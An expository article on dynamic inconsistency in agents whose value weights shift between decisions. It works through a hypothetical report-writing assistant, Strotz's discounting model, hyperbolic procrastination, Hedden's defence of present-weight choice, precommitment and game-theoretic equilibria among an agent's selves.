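# Dynamic inconsistency in agents whose value weights shift between decisions

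## How changing weights make an agent disagree with itself

Dynamic inconsistency is a conflict between an agent's plans and its own later choices. The agent decides today what it wants to do next week, but when the time comes it prefers something else, even though nothing unexpected has happened. Economists have studied the problem since the 1950s, mostly thinking of people who intend to save money and then spend it. Philosophers treat it as part of the theory of dynamic choice, the study of how a series of decisions can serve an agent badly even though each one looks sensible when the agent makes it.

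The definition includes the words "nothing unexpected" to exclude changes of plan that the earlier self would have approved. If a woman planned to walk but takes the bus because of a sudden storm, her earlier self would have approved. A dynamically inconsistent agent may foresee every fact, including what it will later want, and still object in advance to the choice it will make. The terms "earlier self" and "later self" here mean only the same agent at an earlier and a later decision.

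Such conflicts can arise when an agent cares about several things and circumstances change how much each of them counts. At any single decision, the agent can rank all its options from best to worst, and trouble arises only when that ranking conflicts with a later one. By contrast, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a job seeker whose preferences run in a circle: he prefers the stimulating job to the middling one, the middling one to the well-paid one, and the well-paid one to the stimulating one. He can get into trouble even if his preferences never change.

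### The weighted-sum model

Suppose an agent has values numbered 1 to $n$. Each value gives every outcome $x$ a score, $v_i(x)$. In a situation $s$ each value also has a weight, $w_i(s)$, which is never negative, and the weights of all values sum to one. The agent's overall score for the outcome is

$$U_s(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(s)\, v_i(x),$$

and it chooses the option with the highest score.

Only the weights change in this model. Two selves of the same agent agree on every fact about an outcome, including how well it does by each value, and differ only over how much each value counts. The weights depend on the situation $s$ of the self who is deciding, not the situation in which the outcome will occur. If they depended on the outcome's situation, both selves would apply the same weights to it, and the shift would not make them disagree.

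The weighted sum assumes that a large enough gain on one value can make up for a loss on another, at a rate that is fixed within each situation. It therefore does not fit an agent that refuses to be dishonest no matter how much it would gain on other values.

### Why a trained agent might have shifting weights

Shard theory, a 2022 proposal by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner about how values form, gives one reason to expect such agents. It starts from reinforcement learning, in which a reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The smile activates the brain's reward system, which strengthens the thoughts that came before it, such as the decision to spend time with the friend. The result is a "friendship-shard", an influence on decisions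 that is active when the friend is nearby.

Udell (2022), in *Shard Theory*, states the idea for reinforcement learners in general, both artificial networks and brains. His example is a baby who moves at random until a lollipop lands on its tongue. The sugar triggers a reward circuit, which crudely reinforces whatever computations were running in the brain just before. Some of these responded to a bright red disc in the middle of the baby's view, and they will now fire when a red disc is in view and stay quiet otherwise. Over many rewards in many settings, training leaves behind a collection of influences, each active in circumstances like those in which it once led to reward.

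Udell suggests that a utility function takes the form of shards in an agent too small to hold a complete one, with each shard supplying a term. This is close to the formula above, where $v_i$ would be the shard's contribution and $w_i(s)$ would be how strongly the situation activates it. He applies this idea to people who alternate between avoiding the bar and binge drinking. Most of the drinker's shards together keep him away from anything to do with alcohol, until a drink appears in front of him and the alcohol shard controls what he does.

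Udell presents this as a conjecture that he expects will probably not work out. He says it has trouble explaining why people get better with age at seeing which of their past actions were mistakes, since on his account the circuits that assign credit stay as crude as they were in infancy. The weighted sum also simplifies the theory. On his account, a small shard may be only a reflex, which doesn't score anything, while large shards bargain with one another. The whole agent would resemble something that maximises a blend of their aims only if they bargained perfectly. Shard theory therefore gives a reason to study agents with shifting weights, but it leaves open whether any trained system is one. The algebra doesn't depend on where the weights come from.

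### An assistant with a deadline

An assistant that writes reports might have two values, thoroughness and speed. Its weights are 0.7 for thoroughness and 0.3 for speed when no deadline is near, and they swap when one is.

While calm, the assistant can deliver a medium-length report (S), deliver a quick one (B), or start a long one. If it starts the long one, it must decide again near the deadline whether to finish it (A) or abandon it and turn in a late quick report (B-minus). B-minus is worse than B because the assistant has already spent some of its time on the long report.

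| Option | Thoroughness | Speed | Score when calm | Score near the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, finished long report | 10 | 2 | 7.6 | 4.4 |
| S, medium report | 6 | 5 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| B, quick report | 4 | 9 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| B-minus, late quick report | 3 | 8 | 4.5 | 6.5 |

The score of A when calm, for example, is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6.

The calm assistant likes A best by a wide margin, so it would most like to start the long report and finish it. Near the deadline, S and B are no longer available. The assistant must choose between A at 4.4 and B-minus at 6.5, and it now prefers to abandon the report. It has learned nothing new in the meantime. It knew about the deadline from the start, and it may have known exactly what its weights would be by then. This is dynamic inconsistency because the earlier self wants A at the second decision and the later self prefers B-minus.

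### When two selves disagree

Whether a change of weights makes an agent disagree with itself depends on the options. For two values, the condition for disagreement is short enough to derive in full.

Let option $x$ beat option $y$ by $g$ points on thoroughness, and let $y$ beat $x$ by $l$ points on speed. Writing $w_1$ for the weight of thoroughness and $w_2$ for the weight of speed, the agent prefers $x$ in situation $s$ when what it gains counts for more than what it loses:

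$$w_1(s)\, g > w_2(s)\, l, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \frac{w_1(s)}{w_2(s)} > \frac{l}{g}.$$

The right-hand side depends only on the options and is the rate at which they trade one value for the other, measured in points of speed lost per point of thoroughness gained. The left-hand side is the self's weight ratio, which is the highest such rate that self will accept. Two selves therefore disagree about the pair exactly when the options' rate lies between the two selves' weight ratios.

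Compared with B, the long report A gains 6 points of thoroughness and loses 7 of speed, so each point of thoroughness takes 7/6 (about 1.17) points of speed. The assistant will give up as many as 7/3 (about 2.33) points of speed per point of thoroughness when calm, but only 3/7 (about 0.43) near its deadline. Since 7/6 lies between these limits, the assistant ranks A and B in opposite orders in the two states. The choice it actually faces near the deadline is between A and B-minus, and the rate for that choice, 6/7, also lies between the limits.

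Changing weights don't cause disagreement when one option is better on both values. B scores one point higher than B-minus on both thoroughness and speed, so it leads by exactly one point in every situation, provided the weights sum to one. Both selves therefore think B-minus is the worse report, and it is a dominated outcome for any agent that could have had B.

The two selves can also agree when each option is better on something, if both accept the trade-off or both reject it. Suppose a fuller version of the medium report scores 9 on thoroughness and 4 on speed. Compared with S, it gains three points of thoroughness and loses one of speed, a rate of 1/3. Even the hurried assistant accepts this rate, giving the fuller report 5.5 and S 5.3. Both selves therefore prefer the fuller report, although their weights are very different.

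The size of the shift matters for the same reason. If the deadline had moved the weights only to 0.5 each, the assistant would have scored A at 6.0 and B-minus at 5.5, and it would have finished the long report as planned. It abandons the report only if the weight on thoroughness falls below 6/13, or about 0.46.

Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change an agent's choices. For example, an assistant with weights of 1.4 and 0.6 would give every option twice its calm score and rank the options in the same order. The model can therefore make the weights sum to one without affecting any choice.

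The same result holds with more than two values. If two selves give some pair of values different relative weights, it is possible to construct two options that differ only on those values and that the selves rank in opposite orders. The options must trade one value for the other at a rate between the selves' two weight ratios. So any agent whose relative weights change can disagree with itself about some choice. How often it faces such a choice depends on its environment.

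### Strotz's case, in which the weights belong to dates

In the classic treatment, *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), the economist Strotz considered a person who must decide how to spread the consumption of a fixed stock over time. At each moment, the person chooses the best plan for the time that remains. Strotz concluded that someone who is free to reconsider will generally not stick to the original plan, even if all their expectations come true.

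In Strotz's model a plan assigns an amount of consumption $C(t)$ to every date $t$. A person who stands at date $\tau$ values the plan at

$$\Phi_\tau = \int_0^T \lambda(t-\tau)\, u[C(t), t]\, dt.$$

This is the weighted sum again, with an integral in place of the sum. The values are now satisfaction on each date. The function $u$ gives how satisfying each date will be, and the discount function $\lambda$ gives its weight. As the person moves through time, $u$ stays the same for each date, but $\lambda$ shifts so that the present always has a weight of one.

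$\lambda$ depends on $t-\tau$, the distance between a date and now. Strotz explained this with a glass of champagne on the 26th of September. He might give that pleasure extra weight because the date is his birthday, or less weight because the date is still a long way off. The weight added by the birthday stays the same as September approaches, but the distance shrinks, so the champagne may count for more and more. Earlier writers had mostly run the two reasons together, because they have the same effect in a theory with a fixed present and can be told apart only when the present moves.

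Calendar dates therefore cause no inconsistency, and distance usually does. To see when distance is harmless, take Strotz's own years. In 1956 a man divides his spending between 1957 and 1958. One of those years is one year off and the other two, so what matters to him is the ratio $\lambda(2)/\lambda(1)$. In 1957 he looks again. The nearer year is now the present and the other is one year away, so the ratio has become $\lambda(1)/\lambda(0)$. He confirms his plan if the two ratios are equal. For plans to hold whatever the dates, each further year of distance has to shrink the weight by the same factor $k$, and this gives

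$$\lambda(t) = k^t.$$

That is discounting at a constant rate, which Strotz called the harmony case. He also stated the condition more generally, as a requirement that the later self's weights on the dates still ahead be a positive multiple of the earlier self's weights on those dates. This is the rule about harmless scaling from the assistant's case.

With any other function of distance, an agent's earlier and later preferences can conflict. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) note in *Time Consistent Discounting* that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but a month later would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. Hyperbolic discounting, in which weights fall steeply at first and then level off, reproduces this. If the weight of a day is 1 divided by (1 + its distance in days), the later sum initially scores 110/32, or 3.44, and the earlier one 100/31, or 3.23, so the agent prefers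 to wait. Thirty days later, the $110 scores 55 and the $100 scores 100, so the agent prefers to take the $100 immediately.

The disagreement condition explains the reversal. The person prefers the $100 on day 30 to the $110 on day 31 when the weight of day 30 relative to day 31 exceeds 1.1, the ratio of the two payments. That relative weight starts at 32/31, about 1.03, and rises to 2 by the time day 30 arrives, so he first plans to wait and then takes the $100. With a constant daily factor of 0.95, the relative weight would stay at about 1.05, and he would wait for the $110 both times. With a factor of 0.5, he would take the $100 both times. That choice would be impatient, and perhaps foolish, but he would be consistent in the sense that he would never go back on a plan.

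There is no strong reason to expect an agent's weights to have the one shape that keeps its plans stable. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, point out that neither rationality nor observed behaviour implies constant discounting. Paul Samuelson, who introduced it into economics, chose it because it was easy to work with and stressed that it was arbitrary.

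*A New Class of Problems in the Calculus of Variations* (2015) notes that a society whose members each discount at a constant rate may have no constant rate as a whole if the members' rates differ. The same can happen inside one agent with several values. Suppose an agent has two values that always count equally for the present, with yearly discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5. On average, next year counts 0.70 and the year after 0.53, so the second year has about 76 per cent of the weight of the first. Once a year has passed, that figure drops to 70 per cent. The agent can therefore abandon plans that it would have kept if it had only one of the two values.

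In Strotz's model, the weights change only by moving forward with the present. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (2023) distinguishes the hyperbolic discounter, who applies the same list of weights at every date, from an agent whose discount rate itself changes, such as a young person who knows they will weigh the future differently in middle age. The assistant is closer to the second kind, though its weights change with the pressure it is under rather than with age.

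Lattimore and Hutter covered all such patterns over time by letting the agent use an entirely new set of weights on future rewards at every step. They proved that the agent's plans are stable in every possible environment if and only if each later set of weights is a constant multiple of the first over the rewards still to come. The proof centers on a choice between two rewards at different dates, sized so that the agent's first self is indifferent. A later self that weighs the two dates in a different ratio is not indifferent, so a slight change to one of the rewards makes the two selves choose differently.

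By Lattimore and Hutter's result, an agent that ignores all rewards after a fixed date is consistent, because the cut-off doesn't move. An agent that always looks the same number of steps ahead is inconsistent, because its horizon moves forward as it acts. Chess programs and other game players often search to a fixed depth, but Lattimore and Hutter thought serious inconsistency was rare among them, presumably because few games have rewards arranged in a way that brings it out. The theorem covers all environments, so an agent it classes as inconsistent may still act consistently in the one it faces. They also showed that small departures from stable weights, such as rounding errors, lead to only a small loss as measured by the agent's original weights.

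### Four answers

We can't tell from these scores which self is right. The calm assistant scores A above B-minus by 3.1 points, and the assistant near its deadline scores B-minus above A by 2.1, but the margins come from different weights, and comparing them assumes some view of whose weights should count. Strotz thought this was the same difficulty as comparing the welfare of different people, since a person over time is "an infinity of individuals".

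There are four main proposals for what such an agent should do.

- It can act on the weights of the moment, and drop the long report when the deadline makes that look best.
- It can plan around the later self, either by choosing the best plan that this self will in fact carry out or by taking options away from it in advance, which were Strotz's two strategies.
- It can keep to the plan and finish the report against its present weights, a policy that philosophers call resolute choice and that, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen have defended in different versions as rational.
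- It can fix its weights for good, so that no later self will weigh thoroughness and speed differently.

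## Acting on the weights of the moment

An agent that acts on the weights of the moment chooses, at each decision, the option that scores highest under its current weights. This rule is enough for the last decision in a sequence. For earlier decisions, the agent also needs to forecast its own later choices, because the value of starting something depends on whether the agent will finish it.

Acting on present weights and making a false forecast are separate failings, though people often treat them as one. The calm assistant could act on its present weights while foreseeing that it will abandon the long report. It would then expect starting the long report to score 4.5, so it would deliver the medium report, which scores 5.7. An assistant that wrongly expects to stay calm, but always finishes what it has planned, delivers A anyway, and its false forecast does no harm. Naive choice needs both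 failings. The agent picks the plan that looks best now, falsely assuming that its later self will carry it out, and the later self then follows its own weights.

### What the naive assistant ends up with

The naive assistant starts the long report expecting A, abandons it near the deadline and turns in B-minus. It could have turned in B, which scores one point higher on each value, so its choice is worse than B under both its earlier and its later weights.

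The calm self would much rather have had S than B-minus, but the hurried self scores S at only 5.3 and is glad to have missed it.

Naive choice leads to a dominated outcome here only because the assistant loses time when it changes course. If it could abandon the long report without losing time, it would end up with B itself, which the calm self would rank slightly below S and the hurried self would rank first.

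The assistant might make its false forecast because it does not know that its weights will change, or because it knows this but still believes that it will keep to the plan. It ends up with B-minus in both cases.

### Why a naive agent keeps putting things off

Economists use the same distinction to explain procrastination. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) cites the economists O'Donoghue and Rabin for the formal definitions of naive and sophisticated agents. Sophisticated agents correctly predict their own later choices.

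To see how delay builds up, suppose someone must file a form by Thursday, and the effort it takes grows from 10 on Monday to 15 on Tuesday, 24 on Wednesday and 44 on Thursday. He discounts hyperbolically, giving an effort $d$ days away a weight of $1/(1+d)$. Each row of the table gives the discounted effort of filing on each day, as he judges it on the day in the left-hand column.

| Looking from | File Monday | File Tuesday | File Wednesday | File Thursday |
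|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 10 | 7.5 | 8 | 11 |
| Tuesday | | 15 | 12 | 14.7 |
| Wednesday | | | 24 | 22 |
| Thursday | | | | 44 |

On each of the first three days, filing tomorrow looks like the least effort. A naive agent plans each time to file the next day and ends up filing on Thursday, even though on Monday he thought Thursday was the worst of the four days.

Someone with the same weights and a correct forecast would file on Monday. He would know that his later selves will keep putting it off, so he is choosing between an effort of 10 now and a later one that he currently counts as 11. He is as impatient as the naive man and also acts on his present weights, so the two differ only in their forecasts.

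The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who always intends to save for retirement but, whenever the chance comes, prefers to spend the money on one more trivial indulgence first. Her first lapse might surprise her, but after many lapses she has good evidence about what she will do next time, and expecting anything else becomes harder to excuse.

### Two routes past a doughnut shop

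Evans and colleagues wanted software to infer people's values from their behaviour. Such software usually assumes that people choose optimally apart from random errors, so it can misjudge the values of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. The researchers simulated agents with known flaws and asked what an observer could infer from the agents' behaviour.

The agents walk around a small grid looking for somewhere to eat. The grid has a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two identical doughnut shops, D1 and D2. D1 is slightly closer to the starting point, while D2 lies beside the shortest route to the cafe.

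Alice, the naive agent, sets out for the cafe by the shortest route, but turns off near D2 and eats there instead. Her route is not an efficient way to get either meal. If she wanted a doughnut, D1 was closer, and if she wanted to eat at the cafe, she should have kept walking. Beth, the sophisticated agent, has similar preferences. She foresees that she would give in at D2, so she avoids it by taking a longer route to the cafe.

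Both agents discount hyperbolically, giving a reward $d$ steps away a weight of $1/(1+kd)$, where $k$ sets how steeply they discount. They differ only in how they predict their own future choices. Alice assumes that her future self will weigh rewards as she does now, by their distance from the current step. Beth expects her future self to measure distance afresh from each step she reaches, which is how both agents actually choose.

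Suppose, using invented numbers, that $k$ is 1, a doughnut is worth 12, and Alice makes none of the random errors that the simulation allows. D1 is five steps from the start, D2 is six, and the cafe is nine by the shortest route. At the start D1 scores 12/6, or 2, so Alice heads for the cafe only if it is worth more than 20. One step from D2, the doughnut scores 6 and the cafe is four steps away, so she turns off for the doughnut only if the cafe is worth less than 30. If she does both, an observer who knows she is naive can conclude that she values the cafe at between 20 and 30. Evans and colleagues found the same pattern in their model's inferences, where the cafe had to be worth more than the doughnut, but not too much more.

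If Beth's detour takes eleven steps, it beats going to D1 only if the cafe is worth more than 24. If it were worth more than 30, she could walk straight past D2 without giving in. So the value must be between 24 and 30, given her route. At a value of 22, Beth would go directly to D1, while Alice would set out for the cafe and end up at D2 with the same doughnut after a longer walk. Like the assistant's late quick report, Alice's doughnut from D2 is a worse version of something she could have had at the start.

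These inferences depend on what the observer already knows. An agent that makes many random errors could also take Alice's route. If the noodle shop is closed and Beth might not know it, she could have taken the detour to eat there.

More observations can help, although counting choices may mislead. In one test, the agent ate at the doughnut shop on two out of three walks, but the model still assigned a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the cafe. A model that left out time inconsistency inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts.

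The researchers also showed the two routes to 120 people who had already seen evidence that the agent liked the cafe. The participants gave the highest ratings to explanations in which Alice gave in to temptation and Beth avoided it. This supports the model as an account of how people interpret such behaviour, but it doesn't show how many people are themselves naive.

### Hedden's defence of acting on present weights

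In *Options and Diachronic Tragedy*, the philosopher Brian Hedden (2015) calls a case a "Diachronic Tragedy" if an agent carries out a series of actions that it predictably likes less than another series it could have carried out. He argues that such an agent need not have made an irrational choice at any point, even though the losses so far seem to show that acting on the weights of the moment is somehow irrational.

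His 2012 thesis, *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, develops the argument with a case adapted from Derek Parfit. A Russian nobleman of 20 is a fervent leftist who knows that by middle age he will be an equally fervent rightist. At 60 he will inherit $100,000. He can sign a contract now that will give $50,000 of it to left-wing causes, and at 60 he will be able to give $50,000 to right-wing causes. Each self prefers to make his gift whatever the other does. So the two gifts cancel out, and both selves would rather have kept the money.

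Unlike the assistant, the nobleman correctly forecasts what he will do at 60, but the forecast doesn't help him. Acting on present weights can therefore lead even an agent who isn't naive to a result that both selves regret, if neither self can bind the other.

Hedden compares the nobleman's two selves to the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each prisoner does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did. People commonly accept that two rational prisoners can end up betraying each other, and Hedden thinks we should judge the two selves in the same way.

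Each of the nobleman's two gifts was the right choice by the standards of the self who made it, so to call him irrational because they cancelled out, we would have to say that rationality forbids the pair. Hedden replies that rationality can only require or forbid what is an option for the agent at the time. He thinks an option must be something the agent can do and believes is fully under its control, and that an agent's options must depend only on its present beliefs and desires. For example, if a hiker is able to cross a swollen creek but seriously doubts that she can, it would be strange to call her irrational for looking for another crossing.

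Hedden argues that only present decisions meet all these conditions. The young nobleman can decide now to sign, and he can even decide now not to give at 60, but he can't yet carry out that second decision. A series of actions spread over forty years is therefore never one of his options, so it can't be irrational.

This reasoning also applies to the naive assistant. Hedden discusses an agent that makes a plan, wrongly believes it will carry the plan out, and later reconsiders. He concludes that both decisions can be rational given the agent's beliefs and preferences when it makes them. The assistant expected to finish the long report, so starting it was the best decision at first, and abandoning it was the best decision near the deadline, when B was no longer available.

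The defence doesn't excuse every false forecast. In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden holds that an agent's beliefs should fit the evidence it has at the time. If the assistant remembers abandoning its last ten long reports, it has little reason to expect to finish the eleventh. If it expects to abandon the report and believes it can't prevent this, starting anyway would be irrational by Hedden's standard, because it would be choosing an option worth 4.5 over one worth 5.7. Hedden defends acting on present weights, but naive choice only when the agent has reason to believe its forecast.

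### Does it matter that one agent bears the loss?

One objection is that the prisoners are two people serving separate sentences, while the assistant is a single agent that bears the result of both decisions. We expect a person to look after their own future, even though we don't expect strangers to coordinate for each other's benefit.

Hedden denies that the difference between one agent and two matters to rationality. He imagines a teletransporter that destroys a woman in New York and creates exact copies of her in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is the same person as the original, but Hedden thinks we can still say what each copy ought to believe, because that depends only on her current evidence. If rationality doesn't depend on personal identity, two selves can't face special rational requirements just because they belong to one agent. However,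 Hedden's example is about belief, while the objection is about action.

Lenman (2017), in *Reasons without Humans*, a critical discussion of Hedden's book *Reasons without Persons*, thinks the difference between belief and action matters a great deal here. Beliefs aim at truth, so it makes some sense to assess them at a single moment, but actions aim to change the world, and their results unfold over time. Lenman points out that for Aristotle the goal of practical reason was a lasting, settled state, and that Hume may have wanted a life that looks acceptable as a whole. If either is right, an agent can fail at practical reasoning even though each of its decisions made sense at the time.

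Hedden accepts that a person's selves, unlike the prisoners, usually care about each other, but he doesn't think this undermines the comparison. One argument in his favour is that each self's preferences may already include this concern. The young nobleman may care a great deal about his older self and still want to stop him from funding the right.

Hedden also argues that bad results don't prove irrationality. An inflated view of one's own talents can make a person happier and more successful, but it doesn't follow that people with accurate views are irrational. As Lenman reports, Hedden treats stable intentions like a good memory: they are useful, but an agent that lacks them is unlucky rather than irrational.

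This reply answers the charge that one of the assistant's decisions must have been irrational, but it gives no reason to want an assistant that works this way. Someone deciding how an agent should choose can accept everything Hedden says about rationality and still reject the naive method, because that method can leave the agent worse off on every value it has.

Other critics argue that rationality does make demands over time. *A Reply to the Synchronist* points out that we ordinarily criticise people for how they form and reconsider their attitudes, as well as for the attitudes they have at a given moment. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues for at least one such demand, that agents fill in the details of their incomplete plans. By contrast, DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, draws on Hedden's view to question whether rationality requires dynamic consistency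 at all.

Hedden's own position is less favourable to shifting weights than his defence suggests. He gives the example of a physicist who switches between interpretations of quantum mechanics all day without learning anything new. Hedden agrees that something has gone wrong, because the same evidence should lead to the same beliefs, whether in one physicist at different hours or in several physicists in a room.

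Hedden's book makes a similar claim about preferences. According to Lenman, Hedden holds that only one set of preferences over complete ways the world could be is rational given an agent's evidence, and favours a stronger version in which the same set is rational whatever the evidence. If the assistant's two sets of weights rank these possibilities differently, the stronger version implies that at least one of its selves has irrational preferences, even if the assistant never has to choose between reports and never loses a point.

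## Planning around the later self

A sophisticated agent has two strategies, which Strotz called consistent planning and precommitment. In consistent planning, the agent takes its later self's choices as given, while in precommitment it changes them by removing or penalising some of that self's options.

### Working backwards from the deadline

In consistent planning, the agent uses backward induction, solving its last decision first and then working back to the present. An assistant that foresees B-minus therefore delivers the medium report, S. This avoids the dominated outcome of naive choice, although S is still 1.9 points short of A by the assistant's calm weights.

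No agent with fixed weights would prefer S to both A and B. S scores two points higher than B on thoroughness but four points lower on speed, so an agent prefers S to B only if thoroughness has more than twice the weight of speed. S scores three points higher than A on speed but four points lower on thoroughness, so an agent prefers S to A only if thoroughness has less than three quarters of the weight of speed, and both conditions can't hold at once. The calm assistant, whose ratio of thoroughness weight to speed weight is 7/3, prefers S to B but not to A. It chooses S only because it knows it would never finish A. An observer who assumed that the assistant's weights were fixed and that it could finish A could not explain the choice.

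Agents can learn to forecast their own behavior correctly by observing it. Hu and Zhou (2024), in *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems*, study agents who must decide when to stop, such as a gambler choosing when to leave a casino. Each time a naive agent faces the same problem again, she expects her later selves to do what they did last time and chooses her best action accordingly. In a problem with $T$ periods, she behaves exactly like a sophisticated agent after at most $T-1$ rounds. Her choice in the final period is correct from the start because she has no later choices to predict, and each round corrects her choice in at least one earlier period.

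After turning in B-minus once, the assistant delivers S the next time. The man who put off his form until Thursday also needs only one round to learn from his mistake. Both learn this quickly because the model assumes that agents take their own record seriously. Someone who always thinks that this time will be different could go on making the same mistake.

### Binding the later self

Suppose the assistant can use a device that forces it to finish the long report but takes one point off each value. The result, A-minus, scores 9 on thoroughness and 1 on speed. The calm assistant gives A-minus 6.6 and S only 5.7, so it uses the device. Near the deadline, it gives A-minus 3.4 and would switch to B-minus if it could. Strotz expected people to regret such commitments, at least briefly, because a commitment would serve no purpose if nobody ever wanted to break it.

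Since the weights sum to one, a device that takes $c$ points off each value lowers the total score by $c$. The calm assistant would therefore accept the device for any $c$ up to 1.9 points, and a seller who knew this could set $c$ close to that limit.

A penalty can reduce value less than a lock does. Near the deadline, B-minus leads A by 2.1 points, so the assistant will finish the report if abandoning it would take more than 2.1 points off each value. If setting up the penalty takes no points off and the later self can't cancel it, the assistant gets A, at 7.6, and never incurs the penalty.

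Strotz saw precommitment in many ordinary habits. People join savings clubs that pay little interest, and he chose to receive his academic salary over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. But precommitment needn't be prudent, because it serves the weights a person has when making the commitment. A person who buys on credit also binds a later self, often to pay for a present pleasure.

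A-minus is worse than A on both values, but it is a dominated outcome only if the assistant could have had A. The assistant could have had A if it were able to keep to its plan without a commitment device. Strotz's two strategies are based on the assumption that it can't.

### The selves as players in a game

When there are many decisions, economists often treat the agent's selves as separate players in a game. Shefrin (2025), in *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models*, describes this game for someone spending a fixed sum over several dates. Each date has its own player, whose strategy is a rule for how much to spend of whatever money earlier players left. In equilibrium, each player's rule is best by that player's own weights, given the other players' rules. This must hold in every situation a player might inherit, including those that never arise. Game theorists call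 this a subgame-perfect equilibrium, and in this setting it is known as a Strotz–Pollak equilibrium.

In the assistant's equilibrium, the hurried self's rule is to abandon any long report it inherits, so the calm self delivers S instead of starting one. The rule has this effect even though the hurried self never has to decide anything.

In equilibrium, no self can gain by changing only its own move, but all of them might gain by changing together. Suppose the assistant could draw lots to deliver A with probability 1/3 and B with probability 2/3, and that it judges a lottery by its average score. The calm self would give the lottery 6.2 and the hurried self about 6.5, so both would prefer it to S. The assistant still couldn't use the lottery without a commitment device, because it would abandon the long report whenever the draw came up A. Shefrin reports a general result of this kind for hyperbolic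 discounters. The consistent plan is inefficient, meaning that there is another plan all of the person's selves would prefer.

In 1968, the economist Robert Pollak showed that Strotz's solution for the consistent plan was wrong. Strotz worked in continuous time, where each self controls only an instant. He concluded that a person should replace his true discount function with an exponential one that falls at the same rate at the present moment, and follow the plan it recommends, so that only the first instant of the true function matters. But in his derivation, each self only spreads a fixed amount over its own brief interval. It doesn't choose how much to leave to its successors, which is the decision that makes the rest of the future relevant.

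Pollak's counterexample assumes that satisfaction is the logarithm of consumption. A version with three dates shows why this case is easy to solve. Someone has 100 to spend over three years and gives the years weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, from nearest to farthest. He plans to spend 54.5, then 27.3, then 18.2. A year later, his weights on the two remaining years are 1 and 1/2, so he spends 30.3 and leaves 15.2 for the last year.

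If he had foreseen this, he would still have spent 54.5 in the first year. With logarithmic satisfaction, the way his later selves divide the remainder changes his score by the same amount however large the remainder is, so it doesn't affect how much he should leave them. The naive and sophisticated paths are therefore the same. With other measures of satisfaction, foresight can make him spend either more or less in the first year.

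In continuous time, with $T$ as the final date, consumption $c(t)$ on this shared path changes at the rate

$$\frac{\dot c(t)}{c(t)} = \frac{\lambda(T-t)-1}{\int_t^T \lambda(z-t)\,dz}.$$

The rate of decline depends on the discount function over the whole remaining period. A hyperbolic discounter with ten years left might have $\lambda(d) = 1/(1+d)$, where $d$ is the distance in years. The formula then gives a rate of decline of 0.38 a year, while Strotz's rule gives 1. His rule is wrong because it applies the steep discounting of the first instant to all ten years.

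### When there is no equilibrium, or more than one

If there are finitely many decisions with finitely many options, and no self is ever indifferent, backward induction always gives exactly one plan. When the options form a continuous range, indifference can leave no best plan. Suppose the assistant can choose any size of penalty for abandoning the report, and setting up each point of penalty loses it a tenth of a point on each value. It therefore wants the smallest penalty that works. At exactly 2.1 the hurried self is indifferent. If it abandons the report when indifferent, only penalties above 2.1 work, so there is no smallest one. The assistant can improve on 2.2 with 2.11, on 2.11 with 2.101, and so on.

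A modeller can avoid this by assuming that an indifferent self does what the earlier self wants. But with three or more selves, the earlier ones may want different things. In *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) build on a 1973 example by Peleg and Yaari to show that Strotz's account may not be well defined when there are infinitely many choices. They propose a well-defined approximation that no one could distinguish from Strotz's account by observing behaviour.

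Agents that might act forever raise a further difficulty, since they have no last decision to work backward from. Lattimore and Hutter proved that a rational policy still exists for an agent that knows its discounting is inconsistent. There may be several such policies, though, as a simple savings problem shows.

Suppose that each day a person can save, which costs her 1 that day and brings her 1.5 the next. There is a 90 per cent chance that each day will be followed by another, and she gives today's costs and benefits double weight. Taken alone, saving today scores −2 + 1.35, or −0.65, so she won't save if she expects never to save again whatever she does today. But if she expects to keep saving as long as she has never lapsed, and to stop for good if she lapses, saving today also preserves an expected nine further days of saving. Each of those days is worth 0.35, which raises today's score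 to 2.5. Both patterns are equilibria. If she knew which day would be the last, only the first would be an equilibrium, because she would not save on the last day, and so would have no reason to save the day before, and so on back to the start.

Her good habit depends on a threat she may not carry out. After a lapse, she would do better to forgive herself and start again, but if she expects to do that, she loses little by lapsing. Asheim (1997), in *Individual and Collective Time-Consistency*, argues that consistent planning therefore needs a stricter standard than subgame perfection. He analyzes this problem alongside a similar one for groups, whose members may want to renegotiate an agreement when it has to be enforced.

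### How well foresight does in the worst case

Existence doesn't guarantee a good result. Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016), in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, ask how badly a sophisticated agent can do on any task at all. They represent a task as a network of points joined by one-way steps, and the agent must travel from a start to a goal. Each step has a cost. The agent multiplies the cost of the step it is about to take by a factor $b$ greater than 1, and counts all later costs at face value. From a point $u$, it moves to the next point

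$$S(u) = \arg\min_{v}\,\bigl[\,b\,c(u,v) + C(v)\,\bigr],$$

where $c(u,v)$ is the cost of the step and $C(v)$ is the true cost of the route that its later selves will take from $v$. Working back from the goal gives $C$ at every point.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the agent's total cost is at most $b$ times the lowest possible cost. Suppose the bound already holds from every later point. The agent would then score the best next step at no more than $b$ times the cost of that step plus $b$ times the lowest cost from there on, which is $b$ times the lowest total cost. The step it actually chooses scores at least as well. The true cost of its route can't exceed that step's score, because the score multiplies the step's cost by $b$ and counts later costs at their true value. The agent can come arbitrarily close to the bound. For example, if a task costs 1 today or slightly less than $b$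 tomorrow, the agent will wait until tomorrow.

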